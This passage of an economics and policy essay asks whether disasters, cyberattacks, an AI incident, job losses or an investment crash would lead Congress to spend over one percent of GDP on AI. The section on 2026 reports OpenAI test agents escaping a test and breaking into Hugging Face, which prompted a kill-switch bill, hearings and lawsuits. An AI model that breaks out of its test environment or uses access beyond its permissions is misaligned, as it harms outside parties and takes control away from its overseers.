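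Congress kept control of half the money. In October the White House (2001) submitted a plan for the second $20 billion. Congress cut the $7.3 billion proposed for defence by more than half and roughly doubled the amounts for bioterrorism, law enforcement and infrastructure protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Terrorism* (2002). Letters containing anthrax killed five people that autumn, which probably explains part of the change.

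By August 2002 the total for combating terrorism had reached $63.9 billion, or about 0.6 percent of GDP. That month Bush announced that he would not use another $5.1 billion that Congress had made available, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Appropriations for FY2002*.

An attack like this is a visible military threat, so it falls outside the peacetime case. The emergency funding was still less than one percent of GDP, even though Congress was nearly unanimous and the government had run a surplus that year. The larger increase came from the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, as defence spending rose from about 3 percent of GDP in fiscal 2001 to almost 4 percent in fiscal 2004. If a government blamed an AI-enabled attack on a foreign state, military spending could rise by a similar amount, but much of it would pay for troops, fuel and ammunition rather than AI.

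Congress also took over passenger screening, which airlines' contractors had been doing badly before the attacks. It created a federal agency in November 2001, and within a year the agency had hired tens of thousands of screeners. The agency cost roughly $5 billion a year, less than 0.05 percent of GDP, and passengers paid part of that through a ticket fee. Legislators might respond to an AI disaster by taking over AI companies' most dangerous work, but training advanced models costs far more than screening passengers.

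### Why cyberattacks bring so little money

In December 2020, investigators discovered that Russian intelligence officers had entered the networks of at least nine federal agencies through software made by SolarWinds. President-elect Joe Biden asked for about $10 billion to improve the government's computers and security. In March 2021, Congress provided roughly $1.7 billion as a small part of its pandemic relief law. Of this, $650 million went to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks and helps companies defend theirs.

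Two months later, criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days, and drivers queued for petrol. The government ordered pipeline operators to report attacks and improve their security. That November's infrastructure law included about $2 billion for cybersecurity, half of it in grants to state and local governments over four years.

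| Event | Emergency or new money | Share of GDP | Time to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11, 2001 | $40 billion | 0.4% | One week |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | $62.3 billion | 0.5% | Ten days |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | About $1.7 billion | 0.007% | Three months |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | About $2 billion | About 0.002% a year | Six months |

Whether there is an enemy to blame seems to affect Congress's spending less than deaths, wrecked buildings and people who need help immediately. Hurricane Katrina killed more than a thousand people and flooded most of New Orleans. Congress approved more money for it than it first had for September 11, although there was no enemy to fight. Congress spent very little after the SolarWinds hack, even though the attacker was named and the government itself was a victim.

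Legislators' willingness to spend also depends on who bears the loss. Colonial paid a ransom of $4.4 million and repaired its own systems, whereas the owners of flooded houses in New Orleans often had no insurance that would cover them. When a company can pay for the damage, legislators can make it take more care instead of spending public money. Stolen files also give television little to show. The Colonial attack did produce pictures of queues at petrol stations, but the queues ended within days of the pipeline reopening.

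These cases suggest that legislatures could appropriate a large sum after an AI accident if it killed many people or destroyed homes and hospitals. Most of the money would go to rescue, rebuilding and medical care. An engineered disease could cost several percent of GDP, as Covid-19 did, without the government spending any more on AI.

### What governments did after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No one died, but the incident came closer than any before it to the loss of control that safety researchers had warned about. Politicians of both parties reacted quickly.

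The first response was the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) describes its terms. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day. The bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. It would probably not have covered the July break-in, because the agents escaped from a test and used a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

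In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters to OpenAI and Anthropic and called for hearings (Stanciuc, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic on their rogue AI*, 2026). In September, senators from both parties sent questions to OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup Hugging*, 2026).

*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) covers the hearing that followed on September 30. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired it, wanted AI companies to pay for any damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to hold the companies strictly liable when an agent injures someone or damages critical infrastructure, so that victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness or intent.

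The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology also sued OpenAI the day before the hearing, seeking an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's computers, not damages. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but publicly disclosed only 27 of them (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). It seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, any profits from the alleged misconduct and court-ordered changes to the company's practices. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026)).

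If these bills and lawsuits succeed, money will move from AI companies to governments and victims. The main proposal to spend more public money concerned CISA, which had lost nearly a third of its staff under the Trump administration. Raw Story's *GOP rushes to save election security agency gutted by Trump* (2026), citing Politico, reports that within about a week of the disclosure, Republicans who had voted against funding the agency were trying to restore its budget and staff. After the November elections, Bennie Thompson, who is expected to chair the House Homeland Security Committee, promised to speed up hiring and extend the grants to states (Starks, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, 2026).

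These are repairs to an agency that Congress had recently allowed to shrink. CISA's budget before the cuts was about $3 billion a year, so even doubling it would add less than 0.01 percent of GDP. The White House also left CISA out of its AI task force (Geller 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*).

The Senate's main science bill didn't change much either. Four months after the break-in, it offered $8.8 billion for the National Science Foundation, the same as in the two previous years. It also offered $1.1 billion for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the federal centre that tests advanced AI models. The summary by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, mentions no emergency money for AI.

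Two incidents in October drew even less from legislatures, none of which appears to have approved new money in response. On October 21 the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use, released emergency patches for two critical flaws, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily restricted access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Later that month, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026).

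The Binance theft cost about twice CISA's annual budget, and the thieves allegedly worked for a hostile government. But a private exchange bore the loss, and legislators would have struggled to justify replacing the money with taxes. The PHP flaws endangered many more people, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of large-scale attacks by October 26, and legislators rarely get credit when a disaster doesn't happen.

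### Would a disaster lead to more AI or less?

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, told the September hearing, "These are our warning shots." The warning shots that Harris and Harris thought might win record funding were closer to a weapon of mass destruction than to a break-in at a software company, so 2026 isn't a full test of their prediction. But the early response has not been a move towards record funding.

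At a House hearing on December 2, Democrats promised investigations and new rules once they take control in January, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). Members of both parties have outlined a SAFE AI Act, which would require companies to publish and follow safety plans, with penalties for breaking them. Republicans at the hearing were more cautious. Eric Burlison of Missouri wanted to know where existing laws fall short before writing new ones, and doubted that a rule that takes two or three years to develop could keep up with the technology. The two sides disagreed over how far to regulate AI companies, and neither proposed a public programme to build more powerful models.

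Nuclear power offers a precedent for this reaction. In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima power station in Japan. Germany had no comparable earthquake risk, but its government shut eight reactors almost at once, and that June the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to close the rest by 2022. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation, decontamination and dismantling would cost ¥21.5 trillion, about 4 percent of one year's GDP, spread over decades. That money was for cleaning up after the accident rather than for developing nuclear power. Japan did later return to nuclear power, partly because imported fuel was expensive, so such a reaction can fade.

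Nearly two-thirds of Americans already say that AI is moving too fast, so after an AI disaster a politician would struggle to win support for spending $320 billion to speed it up. Stricter testing would be easier to propose, since it costs far less and most voters say they want it.

Competition with China is the strongest reason to expect Congress to spend more on AI after a shock. At the September hearing, Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, worried that slowing down would put the country at a disadvantage. Ruben Gallego of Arizona replied that a government that strictly controls the internet was unlikely to let AI agents operate unchecked. If most members agreed with Ernst, they might fund both safer and faster development. But Ernst was arguing against a pause, and avoiding one requires no public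 money as long as companies keep investing.

Congress could also spend heavily on AI for defence. In October, senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to use defensive AI more and set standards for testing new models (Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial computers, told the Senate that many small and medium-sized utilities lack the staff and money even to monitor their networks.

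Meeting their needs would cost a lot by the standards of cybersecurity, but far less than one percent of GDP. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If Congress gave each of them $1 million to improve its defences, it would spend $50 billion, or 0.16 percent of GDP. Most of that would pay for new equipment and technicians, and only the part spent on AI tools would count as AI spending.

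A severe enough accident might instead convince Congress that private companies shouldn't build the most advanced systems. The government would then have to choose between stopping the work and taking it over. A takeover could cost more than one percent of GDP if the government continued at the companies' pace, as it might if members feared that China would carry on. But Congress would have to give a huge budget to the technology that had just caused a disaster, when a ban or a slower programme would be cheaper.

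### The economic case for spending on safety

Economists' standard method for valuing a small reduction in the risk of death gives very large numbers for AI. Charles Jones starts from the value of about $10 million per life that American agencies use when they weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. If the danger lies within the next two decades, people could spread the payment over 20 years, at $5,000 each a year, or between 5 and 6 percent of GDP.

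In the published version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) puts the figure at 5 percent of GDP and adds that it depends on how effective the spending is. For the United States in 2026, that is $1.6 trillion, five times the threshold. The simple calculation assumes that the spending removes the entire risk. If it removed only half the risk, it would be worth at most half as much.

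Jones also built a model in which spending has diminishing returns. The probability of extinction depends on spending, x, like this:

risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if no one spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that money could remove, and α measures how quickly spending works. In the baseline of a January 2025 draft, the risk is 1 percent over ten years and money can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, cutting the total from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. People in the model weigh this benefit against the consumption they would give up. The model does not include the welfare of future generations.

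The draft reports that the best choice in this baseline is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. It then repeats the calculation 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions, and the best amount averages 8.1 percent of GDP. In about 65 percent of the runs, it's worth spending at least one percent. In a third of them, the best amount is zero because the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it.

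The draft's results look too high, even on its own assumptions. It values removing all of the removable risk at about 60 percent of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost 158 percent of one year's GDP, more than two and a half times the largest possible benefit. The draft appears to measure the value of life in years of income but spending in ten-year periods. With both measured in years, the first dollar spent in the baseline brings only about 40 cents in benefits, so the best amount to spend is zero.

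A higher risk restores the case for spending. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. With a 5 percent risk and the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the corrected calculation gives about 8 percent of GDP a year. Whether spending more than 1 percent of GDP is worthwhile therefore depends largely on whether the risk is closer to 1 percent or 5 percent, and no one can measure it that precisely.

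Even if legislators accepted the higher estimate, they might not appropriate the money. Federal agencies use the value of a life mainly to judge regulations, which other people pay to comply with. No rule requires Congress to match a budget to the number of lives it would be expected to save. Voters also can't see that the probability of a disaster has fallen, and they have seldom rewarded preparation for much more familiar disasters.

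An American programme that made AI safer would protect other countries too, but American taxpayers would bear the whole cost, so each government has a reason to wait for another to act. There may also be too little to spend the money on, because the world probably has no more than a few thousand specialists in AI safety. Employing 5,000 of them at $1 million each per year, to cover both pay and computing, would cost $5 billion a year. A much larger programme would take years to train people or would have to spend most of its money on computing.

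Jones assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much to spend on making it safer. A legislature can also slow development. Limits on AI would have economic costs, perhaps very large ones, but hardly any would appear in the budget as spending. For a member of Congress who takes the risk seriously, a rule like the one in the Kill Switch Act is much easier to vote for than a $1.6 trillion appropriation.

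### If AI caused sudden job losses

Mass unemployment is the shock most likely to push government spending up by more than one percent of GDP. Part of the increase wouldn't need a vote, because state unemployment insurance counts as federal mandatory spending. In most states, it pays people who lose their jobs for up to 26 weeks. In fiscal 2010, after the financial crisis, regular and emergency unemployment benefits together cost about $160 billion, or 1.1 percent of GDP.

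Suppose AI put people out of work and each of them received about $500 a week for 26 weeks, or $13,000. Benefits would reach $320 billion if about 25 million people, roughly one worker in seven, claimed them. If Congress added $600 a week, as it did early in the pandemic, 11 million claimants would be enough. Unemployment on that scale would also reduce tax revenue, leaving Congress less room to fund other programmes.

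The response would depend partly on how quickly jobs disappeared. Competition from Chinese imports cost the United States perhaps 2 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, but the losses built up over years and fell heavily on certain towns. The federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports never cost more than a few billion dollars a year, and it stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022 after Congress failed to renew it. AI could similarly reduce hiring in one occupation after another without any single month looking like an emergency.

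Unemployment benefits wouldn't count as spending on AI, even if AI had caused the unemployment, because they pay for rent and food. Retraining is harder to classify, because South Korea includes training people in its AI budget. Even if it counted, $10,000 courses for 5 million workers would cost $50 billion, or 0.16 percent of GDP, so retraining alone would be unlikely to bring AI spending above one percent.

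Job losses would also change the politics of an AI programme, because its supporters would be asking taxpayers to fund a technology that had just put many of them out of work. A plan to tax AI companies and distribute the proceeds might win more support, and it could greatly increase public spending without building any data centres. Alternatively, a government could argue that it should own the AI systems so that everyone shared in the profits. Any money it spent on them would count towards the threshold.

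### If AI investment crashed

A crash would remove one of the main objections to public funding, which is that companies are already paying for AI themselves. Goldman estimates that AI investment will be $581 billion in 2026. If it fell by half, the drop would be about $290 billion a year, or 0.9 percent of GDP. American output would fall by less because many of the chips are imported, but falling share prices would also make people poorer and less willing to spend.

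Congress has let a technology boom collapse before. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay far more optical cable than customers needed. When the boom ended, investors lost vast sums and WorldCom, one of the largest companies, went bankrupt in July 2002. Congress didn't rescue the industry, but after accounting frauds at WorldCom and the energy company Enron, it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on company accounts, by 423 votes to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. Buyers then bought much of the cable for a small fraction of what it had cost to lay.

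Congress was more generous when a crisis threatened the rest of the economy. Within two weeks of the September 2001 attacks, which grounded flights and frightened passengers, it gave airlines $5 billion in cash and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. In 2008 it rescued the banks. The response to an AI crash would therefore depend on who bore the losses. If shareholders in the largest technology companies lost trillions of dollars, Congress might not rescue them, just as it didn't rescue technology shareholders after 2000. If banks, insurers and pension funds had lent too much to data centre owners, the government would be much more likely to step in.

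Help for those lenders would be a financial rescue, and counting it as AI spending just because their bad loans had paid for chips would be misleading. Help for the data centres themselves could more reasonably be counted. If the government guaranteed their debt after a crash, it might have to assume a 50 percent chance of default and a loss of half the money in each default. The recorded cost would then be a quarter of the sum guaranteed, so guarantees would have to total about $1.28 trillion for the cost to reach one percent of GDP. That is nearly as much as the $1.4 trillion of computing that OpenAI had agreed to buy or rent by late 2025.

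Buying shares in AI companies could push spending past one percent of GDP faster, because the government normally records the full price. But Congress could choose to record only the expected loss, as it did for the bank rescue. A $320 billion purchase might count in full or at less than a third of its price, depending on the wording of the law.

The government could also buy the data centres outright, which would clearly be spending on AI if it meant to use them. A crash would make them cheap. If equipment sold for 40 percent of its original price, everything that companies had installed in the United States in 2026 would cost about $232 billion, or 0.7 percent of GDP. A government could assemble a very large national AI project this way and still spend less than one percent of GDP. It would have to act quickly, because AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones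 appear.

A crash would make such a purchase harder to defend, though. Investors would have stopped paying because they no longer expected AI to earn enough, and members of Congress would have to explain why the government's judgment was better. Supporters could argue that AI still mattered for security even if it wasn't very profitable. But in a recession, their proposal would compete with requests for tax cuts, unemployment benefits and aid to the states.
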